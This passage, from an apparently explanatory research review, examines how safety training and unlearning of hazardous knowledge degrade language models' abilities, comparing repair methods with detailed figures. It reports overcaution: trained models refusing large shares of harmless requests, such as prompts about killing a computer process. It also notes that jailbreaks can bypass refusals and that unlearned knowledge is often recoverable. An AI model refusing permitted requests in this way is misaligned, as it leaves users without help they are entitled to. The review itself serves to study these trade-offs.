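AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 13% means the model solved 4 instead of 12, yet this test counts for a third of the average. If all 728 questions in the three tests count equally, the model's correct answers fall from 586 to 318 after the short refusals and to 548 after the long ones. The large loss doesn't depend on the small test, but the 7-point loss shrinks to about 5. The DeepSeek model's loss of about one point is 2 questions out of 198, which could easily be chance.

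Comparing each model with itself before and after safety training is fair, but the experiment lacks a control run with 1,000 harmless examples in a similar style. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from learning to refuse and how much from five passes over a small, repetitive set of text. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a similar control on Phi-3-mini, and most or all of that model's loss seemed to come from the extra training itself.

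The method is also cruder than a laboratory's. The training data contained only refusals, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in ordinary text. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for its safety stage and aimed to improve reasoning at the same time. Huang and colleagues used only supervised training, and they say their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

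The test includes some mild harms, such as a request for a vulgar word in Spanish. The original reasoning model found the word after a long search through its vocabulary. After training on long refusals, the model still tried to help but wrongly concluded that no such word exists.

Their result contradicts an earlier one. According to Huang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues had reported that training on SafeChain made models safer and even raised some reasoning scores. The two teams' training differed, as SafeChain has about 40,000 examples and Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of its harmful requests. Their near-zero loss on the DeepSeek model suggests that the results also differ because the effect depends on which model is trained.

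### Training data unlike the model's own reasoning

Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it is in a model's own style. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the SafeChain answers, so they probably resemble what the smaller DeepSeek model would have written. The answers were not in the style of s1.1 and LIMO, which lost more capability when trained on them.

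Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this guess into a repair. (The Huang here also led *Safety Tax*, so this is not an independent check.) Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model each example's reasoning and ask it to express this in its own words, then do the same with the answer.
2. Discard any rewritten text that runs past 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) or that comments on the task instead of doing it, and keep the original text in those cases.
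3. Train on the result exactly as before.

Before safety training, s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in *Safety Tax*, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original short refusals cut this to 18.5%, and training on rewritten versions of them cut it to 48.7%. Its average on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original data and to 96.3% with the rewritten data. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

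Rewriting helped less with two other datasets. It raised the average from 40.7% to 44.1% with STAR-1, which already contains careful reasoning about safety rules, and from 21.1% to 42.3% with R1-ACT, which makes the model assess each request in fixed steps. With all three datasets, s1.1-7B remained 9 to 16 points below its starting score.

Xie, Huang and colleagues also tried to test the mechanism. Training on more unrewritten examples, from 100 up to 600, lowered reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. With 600 examples, raising the rewritten share from none to all increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. (Both experiments include a run on 600 unrewritten examples, so 16.4% and 29.0% probably come from different tests.) Accuracy was also higher when the trained model's mathematics answers looked more like the original model's. However, a model that has become bad at mathematics will write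 answers unlike the original's whatever the reason, so the low similarity may be a result of the damage and not its cause. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect on accuracy.

Xie, Huang and colleagues found that the trained models kept repeating set phrases from the safety data, such as the one-sentence refusal. They attribute the low overlap between these models' mathematics answers and the original's to this repetition. Part of the damage may be that the models got used to short reasoning after training on a thousand one-line thoughts.

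In one experiment, they trained s1.1-7B with QLoRA, a memory-saving method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. After training on rewritten data, the model averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly higher than before this training, and 98.7% on the safety tests. If these results hold, the training caused no capability loss on these tests. But the comparison model, trained on unrewritten data, has the same scores on all three safety tests as the model before training, to the decimal. Either that training had no effect or someone copied the wrong numbers, so the gain from rewriting in this setting is unknown.

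### Changing less of the model

Two other repair methods from 2026 keep the training data unchanged and restrict which changes training can make to the model. Their developers tested them on ordinary assistant models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, not on reasoning models, although several of the tests require step-by-step working.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that pick out which earlier words matter for the next one. Before any safety training, they gave each head a conflict score:

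conflict = (1 − cos(safety gradient, ability gradient)) / 2 × exp(G − S)

A gradient here is the direction in which training would push the head's parameters. The first factor is 0 when safety training and ability training push the same way and 1 when they push in opposite directions. G is the head's rank, among all heads, by how much general accuracy changes when the researchers switch it off, and S is its rank by how much refusals change. A head scores high if the two kinds of training push it in opposite directions and general ability depends on it more than refusal does. Cai, Wen and colleagues then trained only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores, on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless.

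On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on four ability tests was 66.10% before safety training, 36.78% after training every head, and 61.34% after training only the chosen quarter of the heads. Both methods gave about the same protection. On Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were 76.89%, 49.91% and 73.29%, but training the chosen quarter gave less protection, blocking 81.50% of attacks compared with 88.67% for training every head.

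Much of the benefit came from training fewer heads, regardless of which ones. Training a random quarter of the heads kept Llama at 57.81% and Qwen at 70.47%, so choosing the heads carefully added only about 3 points for each model. Careful choice had a larger advantage over training the quarter with the highest scores, 5 points on Llama and 18 on Qwen, which supports the idea that some heads are riskier to change than others.

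When they trained every head of Qwen, its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68.63% to 67.81%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91.0% to 24.2%. On a problem about frogs in two lakes, the fully trained model answered 66 without any working, while the version with only selected heads trained worked through the steps and correctly answered 81. The models retained knowledge but had stopped writing out their reasoning, which fits the explanation from habit.

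Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, restrict the direction of each parameter change instead of its location. They take 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and calculate the directions in which the parameters would move to improve each skill. At every training step, they subtract the part of the safety update that lies along those directions. They recalculate the directions every few steps as the model changes. This method applies the constraint in Young's formula.

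Qwen2.5 7B was trained in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 64.33% to 51.94% with plain training, but only to 63.96% with the subtraction. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 44.83% to 95.53% with plain training and to 97.14% with the subtraction. Llama 3.1 8B recovered a smaller share of its loss. Its instruction score fell from 67.28% to 43.25% with plain training and to 57.67% with the subtraction, which also gave slightly less protection than plain training.

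The method protects only the skills the developer picks. In a test on Qwen with the second training stage alone, protecting helpfulness but not truthfulness left the score on short factual questions at 1.94%, while protecting both brought it back to 3.35%, about where it started. On MMLU, which neither direction represents well, the two-stage Qwen model scored 70.64%, lower than the 72.14% after plain training.

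Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tried the older repair of mixing in 10,000 examples of general data. This saved some ability but diluted the safety training, and Qwen's refusal score reached only 73.16%. They also tried LoRA, which like QLoRA trains a small set of added parameters. It made the results of the two-stage training much worse, and Qwen's instruction score fell to 29.39%. Training only a few parameters therefore doesn't reliably preserve a model's abilities.

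### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which *Safety Tax* had left out. It started with reasoning models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and later applied the method to R1 itself, which has 671 billion.

1. Train the model briefly on 100 examples, so that it learns to assess a request before answering.
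2. Choose practice problems of medium difficulty for that model, some about safety and some in mathematics, programming and other subjects.
3. Reward answers to the safety problems on four counts: the working weighs whether the request is dangerous, neither working nor answer contains harmful material, the two agree with each other, and the answer offers useful advice.
4. Reward answers to most of the other problems by checking the final number or running the program.
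5. Where the safety update would harm reasoning, remove the harmful part before changing the model.

"Checkable" describes the mathematics and programming rewards well. The safety rewards are grades from GPT-4o, another language model, working from written guidelines.

To picture the last step on a map, suppose that the change that would most improve reasoning points east, and the safety update goes 3 steps west and 4 north. The method drops the 3 steps west and keeps the 4 north. It would leave an update of 3 steps east and 4 north unchanged, since moving east helps reasoning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' subtraction would remove the 3 steps in both cases. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that, with their correction, the loss of reasoning can't exceed a sum that shrinks with the square of the step size. The proof concerns the training objective, so it doesn't guarantee a score on any test.

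After safety training, the average score on five ability tests rose from 45.94% to 47.39% for the smallest model, fell from 65.50% to 64.82% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.35% to 73.84% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The average weights each test equally, including AIME, which has only 30 problems. The 14-billion model solved 21 of them after training, up from 20, and without that extra problem its average would have fallen slightly. The 7-billion model's average fell by only 0.68 points, but its score on one programming test fell by 6.

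The safety training included mathematics and programming problems, so the model before safety training isn't quite a matched baseline. A model trained on the same problems without the safety rewards would be a better one, and it might have scored higher. Sun, Liu and colleagues also safety-trained their 7-billion-parameter model without these problems, and it lost 2 points on MATH-500 and nearly 10 on the programming test.

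Other safety methods that the team ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model lowered its average by 2 to 6 points, compared with 31 points in *Safety Tax*. STAR-1 lowered it by 4 points, whereas Xie, Huang and colleagues had measured a 17-point loss on s1.1-7B with the same data. The tests and training settings differ, but this again suggests that the DeepSeek models lose less than the s1.1 models. The SafeChain version also refused only 2% of harmless requests, but its safety average was 59%, compared with 52% for the model with no safety training, so its losses may be small mainly because SafeChain changes the model little.

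### How much of the original loss survives

| Repair | Model | Ability: before → plain safety training → repaired | Protection: before → plain → repaired | Share of the loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten short refusals | s1.1-7B | 57.8 → 18.5 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 99.5 → 96.3 | 23% |
| Rewritten short refusals | s1.1-32B | 68.4 → 47.0 → 60.1 | 27.6 → 97.0 → 93.9 | 39% |
| Selected heads | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 → 36.8 → 61.3 | 67.2 → 90.6 → 92.6 | 16% |
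| Selected heads | Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9 → 49.9 → 73.3 | 57.3 → 88.7 → 81.5 | 13% |
| Selected heads | Mistral 7B | 35.5 → 26.1 → 32.5 | 50.1 → 73.0 → 65.1 | 31% |
| Subtracted overlap | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 → 43.3 → 57.7 | 56.6 → 99.9 → 94.5 | 40% |
| Subtracted overlap | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.3 → 51.9 → 64.0 | 44.8 → 95.5 → 97.1 | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek 1.5B | 45.9 → 44.2 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 79.2 → 82.7 | none |
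| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek 7B | 65.5 → 61.8 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 78.7 → 92.8 | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek 14B | 73.4 → 72.5 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 82.1 → 94.3 | none |

*Scores out of 100, from Xie, Huang and colleagues (first two rows), Cai, Wen and colleagues (next three), Sun, Zhang and colleagues (next two) and Sun, Liu and colleagues (last three). Ability is an average of several tests, except for the subtraction method, where it is instruction following. "Plain" in the last three rows means reinforcement learning with a single safety reward. The last column is the repaired model's loss divided by the plain model's.*

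The repairs removed at least three fifths of the loss in every row, and usually more. The remaining loss is about 8 or 9 points with the rewritten short refusals, 3 to 5 with selected heads, and roughly zero with the best reinforcement learning. The large losses in *Safety Tax* therefore seem to come mostly from a poor training method. Part of the improvement came from accepting less protection, as the rows for Qwen and Mistral with selected heads show.

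The ability scores don't count refusals of harmless requests. XSTest measures these with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. The original s1.1-7B answered all of them, but after training on 1,000 short refusals it answered only half. Xie, Huang and colleagues also found that training on just ten short refusals brought the safety average to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for the full thousand. That model still answered only 51.8% of the XSTest prompts, so using less data did little to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

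Safety training by reinforcement learning also raised the share of harmless requests that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused, from 4.67% to 47.67%, averaged over three collections. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the rate fell to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original. The safety scores they report beside the ability average of 64.82% match the version that refused almost half of the harmless requests. On the evidence so far, the training preserves the model's mathematical ability but makes it refuse many more harmless requests.

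Nobody has shown whether the result holds for the largest models. Sun, Liu and colleagues' main comparison for the 671-billion-parameter model includes only one ability test, MMLU, on which the model's score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. Cai, Wen and colleagues had found that MMLU scores can stay nearly flat while mathematics scores fall sharply, so a small loss on MMLU is weak evidence about reasoning.

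### Different costs in different languages

All the ability tests above are in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared the downsides of safety training across English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used 1,800 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, translated with GPT-4o.

Yoon and colleagues tested four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, comparing each with a copy whose refusals they had disabled. Refusing corresponds to a particular direction in a model's activations, and they changed the copy's weights so that it couldn't use that direction, which leaves most of a model's abilities intact. Another language model then read both answers to each prompt and picked the more helpful one. The cost is how often it preferred the copy without refusals, so a cost of 50% means it preferred the copy half the time, not that the original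 lost 50 points on a test.

Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B generally lost more capability in other languages than in English, while the loss for Llama 3.3 70B differed much less between languages. Qwen3 32B lost more in English (57.4%) than in the four other languages that Yoon and colleagues tabulate for it (47.9% on average). They explain that its safety training often fails to take effect outside English, so users of other languages get fuller answers but also more harmful ones. Their summary that non-English users "consistently" lose more is therefore too strong.

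Refusals account for most of the loss from safety training on the hardest of the three prompt collections. On the other two, safety training barely changed how often the models refused, but the judge still tended to prefer the copy without safety training, mostly because its answers were more practical and thorough, a difference that counting refusals would miss. Yoon and colleagues checked the judge against native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, who chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of the comparisons that neither they nor the judge called a tie.

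Yoon and colleagues also ran one experiment with a matched baseline. Starting from the base version of Qwen3 8B, they trained two models on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. The loss of capability from safety training was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Training on English refusals affected English answers most, which suggests that the loss in each language depends partly on which languages are in the safety data. The released Qwen3 32B had a loss of 55.6% in Chinese, almost as high as in English, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to heavier safety training in Chinese.

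## Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model

A model trained to refuse hazardous questions still contains the hazardous knowledge, so an attacker who bypasses the refusal can get it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a successful jailbreak doesn't expose it. Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge, and this loss can be harder to notice than the refusal of a harmless question, because the model may give a wrong answer that looks like any other.

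### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this research uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

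A public list of questions about building weapons could help someone build one. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step in the same research or one component of a cyberweapon, and removed any question their experts considered sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions for a private test. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the sensitive ones, at least in biology.

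Because the benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, a lower score counts as a success even when some of the lost knowledge would be useful to a gene therapist. Of the biology questions, 345 are about viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that research on these vectors has large benefits for gene therapy, but they think the general public has little need for it.

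### Pushing the activations away

Li and colleagues called their unlearning method CUT in the first version of the paper and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) in later ones. It resembles the circuit breakers of Zou and colleagues, since it also changes a model's activations on one kind of text and holds them still on another. CUT works as follows:

1. Run a frozen copy of the model on two short prompts, one telling it that it is a novice at some subject and one that it is an expert. Subtract the expert activations from the novice ones at a chosen layer. The result, h, is a direction from expert towards novice.
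2. Repeat this for a list of keywords, such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing".
3. Train the model on hazardous text so that its activations at that layer move a long way in one of these directions.
4. Train it at the same time on ordinary text so that its activations stay where they were.

The loss is

|a′ − (a + c·h)|² on hazardous text + α · |a′ − a|² on ordinary text

where a stands for the original model's activations and a′ for those of the model in training. The first term is the forget loss, and c sets how far the activations should move. The second term is the retain loss, and α sets how much it counts. RMU has the same two terms but pushes the activations in a random direction instead of towards a novice's. Either way, training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

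The weight α does the same job as the weight in TRADES. If it is too low, the model's handling of ordinary text drifts, and if it is too high, the hazardous knowledge stays. Li and colleagues tuned it for each model and chose 5,000 for Zephyr 7B and 7 for Yi 34B, a Chinese assistant with 34 billion parameters.

The choice of text for the two loss terms matters at least as much. For the forget loss, the hazardous biology text came from the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity text came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For the retain loss, Li and colleagues first collected harmless text in the same fields, including papers on general biology. They found that CUT worked better with Wikipedia articles, because training on text too similar to the hazardous material retaught the model some of it. So the final method does not specifically protect harmless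 knowledge of virology or computer security.

### A small loss on general tests

The scores here come from the CUT version of the paper.

| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Yi 34B, before | Yi 34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
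| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

*From Li and colleagues, in per cent except for MT-Bench.*

CUT reduced Zephyr's and Yi's scores on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions to nearly the level of guessing. It also lowered Zephyr's score on MMLU, a general exam, by 1.5 points and Yi's by 3.9. Unlike in Bai and colleagues' assistant training, the larger model, Yi, lost more. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because it comes from only two models, each with its own settings.

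Three older methods did far worse on Zephyr. LLMU lowered the MMLU score from 58.5% to 45.2% and the MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.00, yet the model still answered 59.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. SSD lowered MMLU to 41.5% and left accuracy on the hazardous biology questions at 55.2%. SCRUB lowered MMLU by 5 to 7 points and hazardous biology accuracy to about 45%. The paper reports two conflicting sets of scores for SCRUB, which differ especially on MT-Bench (7.09 and 1.43).

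The comparison somewhat favors CUT, because SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them. Li and colleagues also note that SCRUB does poorly when the developer can't supply most of the training examples to be forgotten. Still, the older methods show how much capability a model can lose through careless unlearning, and CUT shows that most of that loss was avoidable.

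### How an average hides local damage

Some versions of MMLU weight its 57 subjects equally. If unlearning lowers a model's score in one subject from 60% to 25%, the model does no better than guessing in that subject, but its average falls by only 0.6 points (35/57). The average would fall by the same amount if every subject lost 0.6 points, which no user would notice. Some testing programs weight every question equally instead, so a subject with few questions affects the average even less.

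Zephyr's virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the score for guessing, and its computer security score fell by 13 points. If the subjects count equally, the four in the table account for about 0.8 of the 1.5 points that Zephyr lost on MMLU and about 1.5 of the 3.9 points that Yi lost. Yi's computer security score fell from 84% to 46%, so the model would have lost most of its value to a student revising for a security exam.

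Li and colleagues concluded that CUT "unlearns too much". They repeated the experiment on school subjects, which anyone can study without handling dangerous material. In each case they tried to remove Zephyr's knowledge of one field and keep its knowledge of a related one.

| Field removed | Score in that field | Related field to keep | Score in the related field | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
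| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

*From Li and colleagues, in per cent. The MMLU average includes the removed field, so part of its fall is intended.*

The score in jurisprudence, the theory of law, fell by 39 points, more than the scores in the law subjects that the method was meant to remove. Removing physics did little harm to the mathematics score, but that score had been only 10 points above guessing for Zephyr, so it had little room to fall.

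Li and colleagues used their chemistry questions only to measure hazardous knowledge. They did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They also had doubts about removing cybersecurity knowledge, since defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers. Biology looked more promising to them because some of its knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is mostly useful for attacks.

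One proposed remedy is to run two models. Ordinary users would get the unlearned one, and virologists, security professionals and others whose identity and purpose the company had checked would get the original. Professionals who pass the check would avoid the loss of capability, but students and people whose work only occasionally involves these subjects would not. The company would also have to build a reliable way of checking people.

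### Harmless questions next to the hazardous ones

MMLU's virology and computer security questions are few and fairly basic, so they are a crude test of neighbouring knowledge. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (published August 2026, copyright 2027), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya created a test closer to the hazardous material. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity into 25 categories each, then write four harmless questions of similar technical depth for each category. These asked, for example, how a mechanism works, how a virus evolved or how a doctor diagnoses it. This gave 100 "boundary" questions in each field.

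Researchers tested five unlearning methods on two small open models. To test RMU on Zephyr, they used the unlearned model that RMU's inventors had published, so the result can't be due to a bad reimplementation.

| Zephyr 7B after unlearning with | WMDP biology | MMLU, all subjects | School and college biology | Boundary questions, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
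| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

*From Diamant and colleagues, in per cent.*

RMU lowered the general score by 1 point, the school and college biology score by 3, and the boundary score by 51. The damage barely showed even on a test restricted to biology. The 47% is based on only 100 questions and could easily be off by 10 points either way, but an error of that size would hardly change the conclusion.

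The 51-point figure comes from one model, one method and one field. RMU did much more general damage to Llama 3 8B, where the MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2% after biology unlearning and to 23.0%, worse than guessing, after cybersecurity unlearning. Diamant and colleagues unlearned this model themselves, and their settings may have been poor, since other researchers have reported only small MMLU losses for unlearned versions of it. On Llama, the clearest case of a large boundary loss with little general damage came from ELM, which trains the model to imitate the predictions of someone ignorant of the subject. After cybersecurity unlearning with ELM, MMLU fell by 6 points and the boundary score by 59.

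The five methods rank in the same order on the hazardous questions and on the boundary questions. NPO removed the most hazardous biology and left the fewest correct boundary answers, while SimNPO removed the least and left the most. The two rankings also match for Zephyr in cybersecurity, where boundary scores ran from 30% with OrthoGrad, which removed the most, to 62% with SimNPO. On Llama the rankings are similar but not identical. General scores on MMLU don't follow this pattern, since RMU has the best score but removed the second-least hazardous biology. Five methods are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that the methods differ mainly in how much they remove from the whole area, and hardly at all in how well they separate its harmful part from its harmless part.

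At each step, OrthoGrad removes the part of the unlearning update that would affect a small set of examples worth keeping, much as Sun, Zhang and colleagues did in safety training. Zephyr still scored only 36% on the boundary questions after this treatment. A method of this type protects the knowledge its examples represent, and these examples probably did not cover harmless virology at this level.

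Giving a model a few worked examples doesn't reliably bring back the lost knowledge, though it restored much of the ability that GPT-3 lost in assistant training. When Diamant and colleagues put harmless biology questions and their answers before each new question, Zephyr's score with RMU fell from 47% to 25%. The exception was the model with ELM, whose score rose from 28% to 93%, so it had kept the knowledge but stopped using it.

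The boundary questions have weaknesses. A cybersecurity expert checked the cybersecurity ones, but only language models checked the biology ones, because human experts would have taken too long. The original Llama got all 100 biology questions right and the original Zephyr got 98, although neither reached 70% on the WMDP questions whose difficulty GPT-5.2 was supposed to match. Questions written by a language model may contain clues, such as a correct option that is more carefully worded than the others. If these do, part of what the unlearned models lost was the ability to spot such clues.

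Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed, so unlearning may provide less protection in return for the lost capability than scores on hazardous questions indicate.

### Neighbours in Wikipedia

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, reached a less alarming result about neighbouring knowledge. They wanted to measure how damage spreads outwards from the target. For each distance x from the forgotten subject, they calculated

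ripple effect at x = average, over subjects at distance x, of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

To apply this to hazardous biology, they built their questions automatically:

1. A language model named the main topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics, such as anthrax.
2. A search program ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic, by comparing numerical summaries of the texts.
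3. The language model listed the main facts in each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.

This produced 352,961 different questions. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other kinds of influenza, articles around rank 200 cover general virology, and those beyond rank 500 are unrelated, such as one on a database program.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. With nearly all of them, accuracy fell most on subjects close to the target, and the loss shrank with distance. Two methods, GradDiff and TAR, caused large losses at every distance. RMU and ELM produced almost the same pattern of losses on other models (including Yi 34B for ELM) as on Llama, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

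Rinberg and colleagues also found that, after unlearning, models did badly on the WMDP questions but much better on new questions about the most closely related subjects. They took this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular wordings and leaves most of the underlying concepts intact. If so, neighbouring knowledge survives well, but the hazardous knowledge may survive too.

### Why the two tests disagree

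In the test by Diamant and colleagues, Zephyr lost 51 points on the boundary questions and 34 on the hazardous ones. In RippleBench, scores fell much less on neighbouring subjects than on the hazardous questions. The choice of model probably explains little of this difference, because Rinberg and colleagues also tested RMU on Zephyr and found about the same curve as on Llama.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the loss in percentage points. Zephyr began with 98% on the boundary questions and 66% on the hazardous ones, so it had further to fall on the boundary questions. A fairer measure is the share of its advantage over guessing that it lost, which was 70% for the boundary questions (51 of 73 points) and 84% for the hazardous ones (34 of 41 points). On this measure, both studies found a smaller loss on neighbouring knowledge than on the target knowledge, though the difference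 was not large in the first.

The two teams also define neighbours differently. Diamant and colleagues started from the categories of the hazardous questions and told GPT-5.2 to copy the questions' style and technical depth. Rinberg and colleagues used whichever Wikipedia articles had similar text, and some of these are barely related to the original subject. For example, the nearest articles to Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, include a music album of the same name and the food dye Citrus Red 2. A model could lose most of its knowledge of herbicides and still answer questions about the album.

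The questions also differ in difficulty. Rinberg and colleagues paid members of the public to answer a sample of their questions, chosen to be easy enough for non-experts. Without seeing the facts behind the questions, these people got nearly half right. General knowledge and common sense are enough to answer many questions like these, so a model may get them right even after it has lost its specialist knowledge.

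If unlearning acts mainly on wording, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest, that could explain both results. The boundary questions are worded like the hazardous ones, so they trigger the same disturbance in the model. Encyclopedia questions are worded differently and mostly don't. The model would then be least reliable on the most technical questions. A vaccine researcher asking about a viral protein would get poor answers, while a school pupil asking about flu would notice no change.

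RippleBench also has a flaw that could have distorted the measured losses. The right answer is C for 44% of its questions, B for 38%, A for 10% and D for 8%. Rinberg and colleagues say that this doesn't affect their results, because the original and the unlearned model see the same questions. But badly damaged models may give the same letter every time. Several of the models that Diamant and colleagues tested scored exactly 25% on the boundary questions when worked examples came first, which is what a model that always gave one letter would score on a balanced test. On RippleBench, such a model would score 44% if it always answered C but 10% if it always answered A, so the measured loss depends partly on which letter a damaged model tends to give.

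Both studies compare the unlearned model with the original, and neither shows how much of the loss on neighbouring subjects was avoidable. Some of it may be inevitable. Rinberg and colleagues cite an argument by Barez and colleagues that a model can rebuild a removed ability by combining pieces of harmless knowledge, so removing the ability completely would also mean removing some of those pieces.

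### Knowledge that shares the same parts of the model

The usual explanation for damage to neighbouring knowledge is entanglement, meaning that a model uses some of the same internal features for the unlearned subject and its neighbours. Young's theory makes a similar assumption about safety and ability. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the entanglement explanation by training models with different degrees of entanglement and then unlearning the same subject from each.

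Researchers trained six language models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters, and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. They reserved a small part of each network for biology, including one of the 32 attention heads in every layer. During some of the training, biology articles could change only this part, and the researchers switched it off for a random tenth of the other articles. The share of training done this way ranged from 0% for the first model to 100% for the sixth. The larger this share, the more a model's activations for biology differed from those for other subjects.

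Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to all six models and compared them at the same amount of forgetting. They measured both forgetting and damage to other knowledge by how much worse a model became at predicting text. With RMU and with a method that reverses ordinary training on biology text, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary model. With the third method, which pushes all the parameters away from their starting values, they suffered about three quarters as much, and the difference from the ordinary model was within the margin of error.

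The experiment is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the special training may have changed the models in other ways. The evidence is weaker for the neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science). The reversed-training method again did about a quarter as much damage to them in the least entangled models, but RMU showed no clear difference. Its effect on these subjects was very small in all six models, perhaps too small to compare. The models were also tiny, and the experiment measured text prediction, which could miss the kind of failure that the boundary questions revealed.

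If the result holds for large models, how much capability a model loses in unlearning depends partly on decisions its developer makes long before. A developer who knows in advance which knowledge is dangerous could train the model to keep it separate, or leave the data out of training.

### Damage that grows with similarity

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out the link between similarity and damage for a simple case. A program predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and the developer wants it to forget one training example. The developer reverses the usual training on that example, so that the program's prediction for it gets worse. Dolgova and Stich compared the outcome with the ideal, a program trained again from scratch without the example. For any other example, the extra error is approximately

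(overlap with the forgotten example)² × a constant

The overlap between two examples is the sum of the products of their features. For examples of equal length, it depends only on the angle between them. An example with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten one has 81 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.1, and an example at right angles to it has almost none. The damage to similar knowledge therefore follows from reversing the training of a system that uses the same weights for every example, and isn't peculiar to language models.

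They found the same pattern in image classifiers. They tried to remove the influence of half the couch training images from a network trained on CIFAR-100, and compared several unlearning methods with retraining.

| Method | Test accuracy, all 100 classes | Test accuracy, couches | Accuracy on the deleted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the images | 72.1 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
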